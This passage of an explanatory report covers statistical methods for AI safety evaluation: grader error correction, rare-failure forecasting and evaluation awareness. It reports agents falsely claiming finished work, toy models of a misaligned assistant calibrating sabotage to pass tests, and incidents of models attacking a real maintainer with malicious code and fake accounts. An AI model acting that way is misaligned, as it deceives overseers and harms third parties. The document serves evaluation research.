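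The fitted model can also reveal odd patterns, such as an AI model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, in some cases only on certain questions. A test for odd patterns caught at least 80% of these selective cases, with a 10% false-alarm rate. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of selective behaviour by at least eight, which would raise a prior probability of 5% to about 30%. Equal caution on every question is harder to detect this way, and the evaluator would need an earlier estimate of the model's ability to compare against.

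In a factor analysis of the same safety benchmarks, three factors explained 77% of the variance between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and a factor for harm in context. Scores on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging all eight benchmarks into one safety score would partly cancel these differences, so a network should give the factors separate variables.

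The number of factors depends heavily on the data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors across 44 benchmarks and 60 models. They note that rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

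More data don't always separate the best models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models on 858 questions, but the uncertainty intervals were still too wide to rank the leading models decisively on each capability.

These models predict other test results fairly well. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 language models from their answers to some mathematics questions, then predicted whether they would answer others correctly. The average AUC was above 0.81 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 across benchmarks. AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) has the same goal but uses several latent capabilities instead of one.

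Kearns' structured capabilities model, which adds an AI model's size as a cause of its capabilities, made better predictions on average than a model based on scaling laws, but the evidence for it is weaker than this suggests. Kearns used results for 4,395 AI models on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, the method estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the held-out task from the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the scaling-law model. Kearns' model had a lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

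It is also unclear whether including size removed the dominant factor. In an ordinary linear factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns' model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. A version that left out size and kept only the model's curved relation between capability and score gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to account for most of the change.

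None of this establishes what causes the scores. Kearns says there is no rigorous basis for causal claims from a purely observational model. The refusal factor could be a single disposition in each AI model, or it could reflect developers who train for several kinds of refusal at once. To investigate, one could train a model to refuse one kind of harmful request, then measure how often it refuses other kinds and harmless requests that look harmful. If only refusals of the trained kind changed, the factor would seem more likely to reflect developers' habits, and a network should not use it as a cause of incidents.

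## Working without reliable grading

The estimates from few runs depended on someone being able to tell whether each of the agent's reports was honest. A log can show whether the agent opened a file, but not whether it reviewed the file carefully or whether a technically accurate report is misleading. Experts can judge a few hundred such reports, but for thousands, developers usually use another AI model as the grader, which also makes mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the lack of ground truth for open-ended output among the unsolved problems in AI measurement.

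### The grader as a variable

In the coding agent's network, the arrow from Tendency to Test result omits a step. A fuller graph has an arrow from Tendency to Report, which is honest or false, and another from Report to Flag, which is what the grader records. Of these three variables, only Flag is observed. Guerdan and colleagues place this kind of measurement model between an outcome and its proxy label. Anything else that influences the grader, such as a report's length or confident tone, needs its own arrow to Flag.

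The table for Flag holds the grader's sensitivity and specificity for a single report, whereas the 0.70 and 0.90 used earlier described a whole test's verdict on an agent. Suppose the grader flags 80% of false reports and leaves 95% of honest ones unflagged. A perfectly honest agent would still have a 64% chance of at least one flag in 20 jobs, so the developer can't treat every flag as a failure.

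### Correcting for known errors

Flags come from both kinds of report:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader flags 12% of reports, the estimate is 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. With a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimate is 0.02/0.70, or about 2.9%. A developer who accepts a rate of up to 5% would withhold the agent in the first case and release it in the second. Specificity has this large an effect because most reports are honest. Of every 120 flags, about 45 are false alarms at a specificity of 0.95, and about 97 at 0.90. Sensitivity matters less here. At a specificity of 0.95, any sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.90 gives an estimate between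 8% and 11%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected flagged rate is too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common. For this grader, the two kinds of error cancel only when the true failure rate is 20%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. With 12% flagged, any specificity below 0.88 makes the estimate negative, which means the assumed specificity is too low or the sample happened to contain few flags. A Bayesian network avoids this by treating the error rates as uncertain and restricting the true rate to values between 0 and 1.

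The true failure rate is harder to estimate when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI grader for agents that handle transactions. The grader detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that, without human labels, a 0% flag rate can't put any limit on the true failure rate. If such labels had shown that the grader flags 20% of individual failures (a sensitivity of 0.20), 300 cases without a flag would limit the true rate to about 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.01, they would hardly limit it.

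### Error rates that don't transfer

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on new cases as on labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often scientific reviewers make similar points. The AI grader had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on labelled pairs, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the rates held for those too. Even if they did, three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a specificity from about 0.91 to 0.99, and the decision about the coding agent could be reversed within that range.

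Comparisons between AI models are especially vulnerable. Suppose a second agent also makes false reports 9.3% of the time, but writes them so convincingly that the grader catches only half. The grader would flag 9.2% of its reports. A developer who corrected this figure using the grader's sensitivity of 0.80 for the first agent would get 5.6%, and would wrongly conclude that the second agent was more honest than the first.

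*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting two models' scores with one shared set of grader error rates made a wrong comparison worse. Gemma 3 answered a set of biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but the AI grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader no better than chance, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The uncorrected scores put Gemma about 13 points behind Qwen, and the correction widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

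Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's quality separately for each model. This check would have given a warning in biology, but it is not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models' true scores were nearly equal and the grader's quality did not clearly differ between them, yet applying the same correction to both still placed Gemma behind with high confidence.

### A few expert labels and many AI grades

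Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average directly, without using the grader's error rates. Suppose the AI grader flags 12.0% of 2,000 reports as false. Experts label another 250, chosen at random from the same jobs, and judge 10.4% false, while the AI grader flags 13.6%. The grader overstates the rate by 3.2 points on the labelled reports, so the PPI estimate is 12.0 − 3.2 = 8.8%.

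A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the AI grades count:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (AI rate on the large set − AI rate on the labelled set).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI grader. The best value is higher for a better grader. Here it is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 9.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method can for yes/no grades without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example, at a true rate of 9.3%:

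| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 250 expert labels alone | ±3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.4 |
| PPI | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels alone. Even if the AI graded an unlimited number of reports, the correction's margin would only narrow to ±4.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few human labels used to estimate the AI's error rates. Lee and colleagues also found, for all seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena data, that the human labels alone would have given a lower variance than the corrected AI grades. The correction did better than the human labels alone on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

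Experts working alone would need about 417 labels to match the PPI++ margin, so the AI grader saves 40% of their work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades. Developers testing their most capable model will often have no grader more capable than that model.

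PPI needs the labelled reports to resemble the rest. Suppose the experts instead label a collection in which half the reports are false, to study the grader's mistakes quickly. The grader would flag 42.5% of this collection, so PPI would add 7.5 points to the 12%, for an estimate of 19.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 9.3%, because the grader's error rates do not depend on how many reports are false. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI++ therefore seems the better choice for a fresh random sample, and Rogan–Gladen for an old or deliberately unbalanced one if the grader's error rates still hold.

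Experts may also prefer to label reports that look suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume that nobody chooses cases based on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

Expert labels contain errors too. Walter and Irwig, reviewing medical tests, warn that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Suppose 10% of reports are false, and experts detect false reports with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A third of the reports they call false are then honest, so a perfect AI grader would appear to miss a third of all false reports. If the same confident prose misleads both the AI grader and the experts, the bias goes the other way and the AI grader looks better than it is.

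### Estimating the errors without any labels

With several graders and no labels, a developer can try to infer the graders' error rates from their pattern of agreement. This approach uses a latent-class model, in which each report belongs to a hidden class, honest or false. Dawid and Skene published the usual method in 1979. It starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer, estimates each grader's errors against that answer, then recalculates the answer with more weight on the better graders. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

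Whether the data can determine the true rate depends partly on how many unknowns there are. Two graders can produce four results for a report: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of reports with each result add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the true rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.

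| Graders | Populations | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The shortage in the first row means that different combinations of true rate and grader accuracy can produce the same results. Suppose that, of every 1,000 reports, two equally good graders both flag about 66, each flags about 59 that the other passes, and both pass 816. A true rate of 10% with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 gives exactly these results, but so does a true rate of 20% with a sensitivity of 0.575 and a specificity of 0.9875. More reports would not help the developer choose between them. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a similar problem in practice. With one expert and one crowdworker as the human raters, its estimates of their error patterns were barely distinguishable.

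Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different rates of disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds one unknown and three free frequencies. They applied two tuberculosis skin tests to 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% and 71.7%, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates agree well with the 3.0% and 3.3% missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study.

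Adding a third grader also supplies enough frequencies, as the last row shows. In both cases, swapping "honest" and "false" throughout still fits the frequencies equally well. Assuming that the graders do better than chance removes this ambiguity.

For the coding agent, the two populations could be short and long jobs, if false reports are more common on long ones. But the grader's error rates might also differ between the two, because long reports may be harder to judge. Using two different agents is risky for the reason Fiedler found.

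*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) confirms that three ratings per item can be enough if they are independent given the truth. Repeated answers from one AI model seldom are, so asking one AI grader the same question three times seldom substitutes for using three graders. Even when the votes are independent, taking the majority can make the results worse. The smallest model in that study accepted 78.6% of wrong answers, and the majority of five independent votes from such a model would accept 93%.

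### When agreement looks like accuracy

All of these counts assume that graders err independently once the truth about a report is given. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. (Their own example used two skin tests, which could well fail on the same people.)

Suppose 20% of the coding agent's reports are false, and half of those are so convincing that AI graders treat them exactly like honest reports. Each grader flags 90% of the other false reports and 5% of everything else. The votes will look the same as if 10% of reports were false and every grader had a sensitivity of 0.90. A latent-class model will return those figures, although the true rate is 20% and the true sensitivity is 0.475. The model will fit the votes perfectly, and adding a hundred more graders that miss the same reports would make its estimates more precise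 without correcting them.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove more generally that if graders' errors may depend on each other in any way, the votes alone are compatible with every true rate from 0 to 100%, because the votes might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that false reports attract at least as many flags as honest ones does not narrow this range, since both could still attract equally many.

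AI graders do share many errors. Kohli had nine AI models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also classified. A standard formula converts the average correlation between graders' errors into an equivalent number of independent graders:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation).

With *k* = 9 graders and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent graders is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of pairs, slightly worse than majority vote at 72.0%. People disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still 2.7.

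More accurate graders may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Ten weaker graders, built from five open-weight models, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent graders. The effective number of graders measures error overlap, not accuracy, and the three stronger models were far more accurate.

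Low correlation between votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a shared blind spot by reversing the correct answers to pairs on which the graders most prone to position bias had already backed the other response. As they reversed more answers, the majority was wrong more often. The correlation between votes on the affected data nevertheless fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would have made the panel look more independent to anyone who saw only the votes.

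### Remedies and their limits

Graders of different kinds are less likely to make the same mistakes. The coding agent could be graded by a program that reads the log, an AI model that reads the report, and an engineer who repeats part of the work. Switching to an AI model from another company helps much less. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs of graders all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier and open-weight graders shared few errors, and that combining 11 of them raised the effective number of graders to 3.8. But the majority vote of the combined group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models from different companies.

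Planted cases give the developer known answers. Engineers can take honest reports, remove a step from the work and leave the claim in place. If the grader catches all 50 such reports, its sensitivity to this kind of report is probably at least 94%. The agent's own false reports may be subtler than anything the engineers invent, so this figure is better treated as an optimistic one. (Training a whole AI model to have a known fault extends the idea from single reports to agents.)

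The developer can also add the shared error to the graph, as a variable for how convincing a report is, with arrows to every grader's flag. Kohli mentions one such method, CARE, whose developers reported up to 25% less error when combining grades. He doubts that it can overcome errors shared so widely. The new variable adds at least two unknowns, which is too many for three graders on one population. Four graders would supply enough frequencies, but they still could not distinguish the convincing reports in the invented example from honest ones, because both get the same votes, so without labels the answer would depend on the prior.

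When labels can only bound the error rates, the developer can report a range for the true rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that if sensitivity is at least 0.80, specificity is at least 0.95 and 12% of items are flagged, the true rate is between 7.4% and 15%, no matter how the errors depend on each other. They also advise keeping each grader's individual votes. When they estimated how much text was toxic in one example, the range was 50% to 71% with individual votes and 35% to 73% with only the vote total for each item. The true figure was 65%.

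If experts can label only a few reports, some should be ones that every grader passed. In the invented example with the blind spot, about 11% of the reports that all three graders pass are false. A sample of 30 such reports would include at least one false report 97% of the time, but would almost never include one without the blind spot. This only works if the experts can recognize false reports that the AI graders passed, which for the coding agent may mean redoing the work.

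## From clean test records to behaviour in deployment

Suppose experts check every report from a test of 300 jobs, redo the work wherever they have doubts, and find no false reports. This is the best result a test of this size can give, but the developer still needs to know what it implies for a million jobs done for customers.

### What 300 clean jobs rule out

If an agent makes false reports on a share *p* of jobs, the probability that it makes none in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 jobs, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would make at least one false report in more than 95% of such tests, so a test with none puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at about 1%. For large *n*, this bound is approximately 3/*n*.

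A rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 false reports in a million jobs. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would pass the test 74% of the time and then make about 1,000 false reports in a million jobs. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, experts would have to check about 300,000 jobs and find no false reports. An agent at that bound would still make about ten false reports in a million jobs.

To calculate the probability that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs a prior. A beta prior gives a probability to every possible rate, which is more than most developers could defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only one or two beliefs, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out the approach.

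Suppose the developer will say only that there is an even chance that the rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to know how probable a rate above 1% is after 300 clean jobs. The worst prior puts all agents that meet the 0.1% limit at exactly 0.1%, where they are least likely to complete 300 clean jobs. It puts the rest just above 1%, where they are as likely to do so as a rate above 1% allows. Of 1,000 agents, about 370 of the 500 that meet the limit pass, as do about 25 of the other 500. The probability of a rate above 1% is therefore at most 25/395, or about 6%. This maximum rises to 37% if the developer gives only a 10% chance that the rate is at most 0.1%. If the developer states no belief, the worst prior puts every agent just above 1%, so the clean jobs give no reassurance.

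The worst prior depends on the question. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers the belief that a program may have no faults. If there is an even chance that an agent has none, and the developer wants the probability of a false report on the next job, the worst prior gives faulty agents a false-report rate of about 0.4%. A much higher rate would probably have produced failures in the test, and a much lower one would add little to the probability. With this prior, the probability of a false report on the next job is at most about 0.09%. The belief may be reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to defend for a coding agent.

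Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied conservative inference to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*. This method protects against an over-optimistic prior, but it still assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

*Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists estimating very small failure probabilities as an open problem. It highlights AI systems that might act harmfully only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail. A small benchmark would almost certainly miss such cases.

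One approach is to measure how close each test came to a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates, for each query, the probability that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, this can be calculated from the probability the model gives to each successive word, so a one-in-a-million chance can be found without sampling a million answers. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, and the paper extrapolates that pattern to the number of queries expected in deployment.

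Suppose the worst of 100 jobs has a 10⁻⁸ chance of a false report and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The forecast uses a pattern from extreme value statistics, in which the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in jobs. Here the exponent halves each time, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 jobs and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. Even if the agent made no false reports on the 1,000 tested jobs, the developer would expect 100,000 customer jobs to include one on which it gives a false report one time in ten.

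Jones and colleagues forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones. A failure with a separate cause, such as an unusual file format that makes the agent skip a step, might leave no trace in the first 1,000 jobs. The method is also harder to apply to a false report at the end of hours of work, because such a report has no fixed wording whose probability one could calculate.

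### Other jobs, tools and customers

Real use never matches the test exactly. In the developer's earlier test of four kinds of job, the lightly pooled rate of false reports was 23.3% for security reviews and averaged 5.6% for the other three. The test had equal numbers of each kind, so the average was 10%. If half of the customers' jobs are security reviews and the rest are split equally among the other three kinds, the same rates give an average of 14.4%.

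This correction works only if the test included every kind of job that customers bring, and if the agent fails as often on each kind in use as it did in the test. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, extend the idea to whole causal graphs. The analyst marks each variable whose probabilities may differ between the two settings, then works out whether the unmarked tables, with some data from the new setting, are enough to calculate the answer. For the coding agent, the marks might look like this:

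| What differs in use | What changes in the network | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers bring a different mix of jobs | The share of each kind of job | The customers' mix, and a tested rate for each kind |
| The agent has new tools | How often it makes a false report | New tests with those tools |
| Customers check its work less | How often a false report causes an incident | An estimate of how much they check |
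| Some users try to provoke failures | Which inputs the agent receives | Tests in which skilled people search for failures |

A failure rate averaged over ordinary jobs, however many, is a poor guide to the risk from users who want the agent to fail, because those users choose their inputs. If one wording in 10,000 defeats a safeguard, ordinary customers will rarely come across it, but an attacker can look for it and reuse it.

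The table also assumes that the agent would handle the same job in the same way whether or not it was a test.

### An agent that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that an AI model detects that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This does not require conscious intentions. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Such behaviour can also arise without anyone programming it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to weed out fast-replicating simulated organisms by checking replication rates during test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the test episodes and quickly everywhere else.

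Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company with a new coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests, will release the assistant only if all are clean, and will then use it on 10,000 jobs. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use.

In the simplest calculation, a misaligned assistant sabotages each job with probability 1%, whether or not the job is a test. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would therefore reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

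Most of that confidence comes from the assumed 1%. If the figure were 0.1%, a misaligned assistant would pass 37% of the time, and a clean record would reduce the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. An assistant that could choose its own rate would have a reason to choose a low one. Suppose it can't tell tests from real jobs and gains only from sabotage after release. Its best choice of *p* maximises

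(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*,

which is the probability of passing multiplied by the number of jobs it would then sabotage. The answer is 1/1,001, almost the same as the 0.1% just considered. The assistant passes about 37% of the time and goes on to sabotage about ten jobs. Testing is still useful in this case, since it catches the assistant more often than not and limits the damage otherwise.

The result depends heavily on the assistant's assumed payoffs. By Kovařík and colleagues' formula, the assistant's best choice is never to sabotage if honest work on a job is worth even a thousandth as much to it as sabotage. Ten thousand honest jobs are then worth as much as ten sabotaged ones and carry no risk of discovery. Nobody knows these payoffs for a real model, or whether it has anything like stable payoffs.

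At the other extreme, an assistant that always recognises a test can behave well in all 1,000 tests and commit sabotage afterwards, so a clean record is no evidence about its intentions. Between these extremes, suppose one real job in 100 contains clear proof that it is real, and no test does. A misaligned assistant could sabotage only those jobs, about 100 of the 10,000, and pass every test, however many the company runs. But if tests often contain signs that they are tests, and real jobs seldom contain signs that they are real, the assistant's best opportunity for sabotage is a job with no sign either way. Some of those jobs will be tests, so the company has a chance of catching it.

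The calculation also assumes that the company would notice any sabotage during testing. An assistant that could insert flaws no reviewer would find could do so in tests and still have a clean record. Kovařík and colleagues present all of these as toy models and warn against trusting their results where the assumptions don't hold. The models are most useful for showing which assumption a safety claim depends on.

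### Adding awareness to the network

In the invented coding agent's network, awareness becomes a variable with an arrow to Test result. Suppose that an agent with the tendency to report undone work reports honestly whenever it recognises a test, so the test flags it only at the false alarm rate of 0.10. Agents without the tendency behave the same either way. If such an agent recognises a share *r* of tests,

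P(clean | tendency) = 0.30 × (1 − *r*) + 0.90 × *r*.

| Tests recognised | P(clean) with the tendency | P(tendency) after a clean result | P(tendency) after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.077 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the agent recognises every test, either result leaves the developer with the prior of 0.20.

Whether more tests would help depends on whether the one-half probability of recognition applies to each test separately or to all of them together. If the agent recognises each test independently with probability one half, and the tests' other errors are independent too, ten clean results lower the probability of the tendency to 0.004. But the tests may share a format, in which case the agent might be equally likely to recognise all of them or none. Ten clean results then leave the probability at 0.11, and so would a thousand.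 Clean results from such tests can lower it below the cut-off of 0.05 only if the developer puts the chance that the agent recognises them all below about 21%, so evidence about recognition is more useful than another clean test.

### Misbehaviour in tests

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on hacking exercises when the model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The model had referred to the people involved as "personas", so it might have attacked only because it thought they were part of the exercise. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI was unsure to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

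Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools, starting just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation to the model's summary of its earlier work. They then let the model continue, or asked it directly whether an attack would do harm. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

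The edits were an intervention on the model's information, and they changed its answers much more than its actions. If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any human user of AI coding tools might have. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which suggests that the model was justifying an approach it was already taking.

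The replays were also simulations, so Mythos 5 may have responded to signs of simulation that the edits didn't remove. They covered only hacking tasks, and The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that it is unclear whether the same faults would appear elsewhere. But Järviniemi and colleagues seem right to recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model can also be wrong to believe it is in a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in other hacking tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

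The problem affects several models to varying degrees. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people. The gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. In separate replays that Anthropic ran from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

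### Good behaviour in tests

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack. Better training may partly explain this, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that such awareness generally led models not to attack. Its clean record is therefore weaker evidence than the same record from a model that did not suspect a test.

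A model may hold back if it suspects an alignment test, but attack if it thinks the target is simulated, because it sees no victim. A network with only one variable for awareness would merge these two beliefs. The difference may matter for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose awareness of simulation was so high that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in an earlier, fully simulated test, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models.

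Researchers can estimate the effect of test awareness by reducing it. One way is to find the internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test and suppress it while the model works. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown almost no misaligned behaviour in evaluations, but misbehaved more after the change. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also found more misbehaviour when they removed awareness of the test from models' reasoning.

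These experiments are better evidence that awareness causes good behaviour than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. They are less useful for estimating the rate of misbehaviour in deployment, because suppressing internal activity may disturb other things the model does, and some of the extra misbehaviour could come from that. This explanation would be less likely if an equally strong but unrelated disturbance had no such effect.

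Another way is to make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Developers can also build tests from real usage, for instance by giving a new agent jobs that customers gave an earlier one, after removing private details. Baek and colleagues mention OpenAI's production evaluations among efforts to make tests more realistic.

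Tests built from real jobs also solve part of the transfer problem, because they start with the customers' own mix of work. However, customers may give a better agent longer and riskier jobs than they gave the old one. The new agent may also take a step that the old one did not, and the developer then has to simulate what would have happened next. Anthropic acknowledges that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones". A model's failure to identify a test when asked is encouraging, but it does not prove that being tested leaves its behaviour unaffected, since Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions in the replays. UK AISI found that two models refused to help with safety research less often than earlier ones had, but it could not rule out that awareness of the tests had changed their behaviour.

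### Misbehaviour performed for researchers

Awareness of being tested might also make a model look worse than it is. Baek and colleagues suggest that some apparent misalignment is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they seem to want to hear. A model that recognises an alignment experiment might misbehave because researchers would find that interesting. Baek and colleagues call this performative misalignment.

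Baek and colleagues found that models classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as evaluations even when their instructions described a deployment. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised this share by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. The researchers argue that a model hiding bad aims should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so misbehaviour despite that suspicion needs another explanation. They acknowledge that this assumes a scheming model would always act on its suspicion.

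They then trained models to be more sycophantic. Three of the four became significantly better at telling researchers' prompts from ordinary ones, and the models' misalignment scores rose by less than five points. The result fits the sycophancy account but could have other explanations.

The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Baek and colleagues compared one model's internal features during misbehaviour it took to be monitored and misbehaviour it took to be unmonitored. Features linked to ratings differed most, with a mean activation of 0.07 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, while features linked to detection hardly changed. But the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.02, so the difference could easily be chance. Strengthening either kind of feature raised awareness by a similar amount, so the method could not separate sycophancy from scheming, and Baek and colleagues say their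 results don't rule scheming out.

For the coding agent, performed misbehaviour would mostly make flags weaker evidence. Suppose it raises the false alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.30 and leaves the sensitivity at 0.70. A flag would then raise the probability of the tendency to 0.37 instead of 0.64, while a clean result would lower it to 0.097 instead of 0.077. A developer who worries about both effects should discount both flags and clean results somewhat, by amounts that depend on evidence about the particular agent, rather than assume that the two biases cancel.

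### What behaviour alone can't identify

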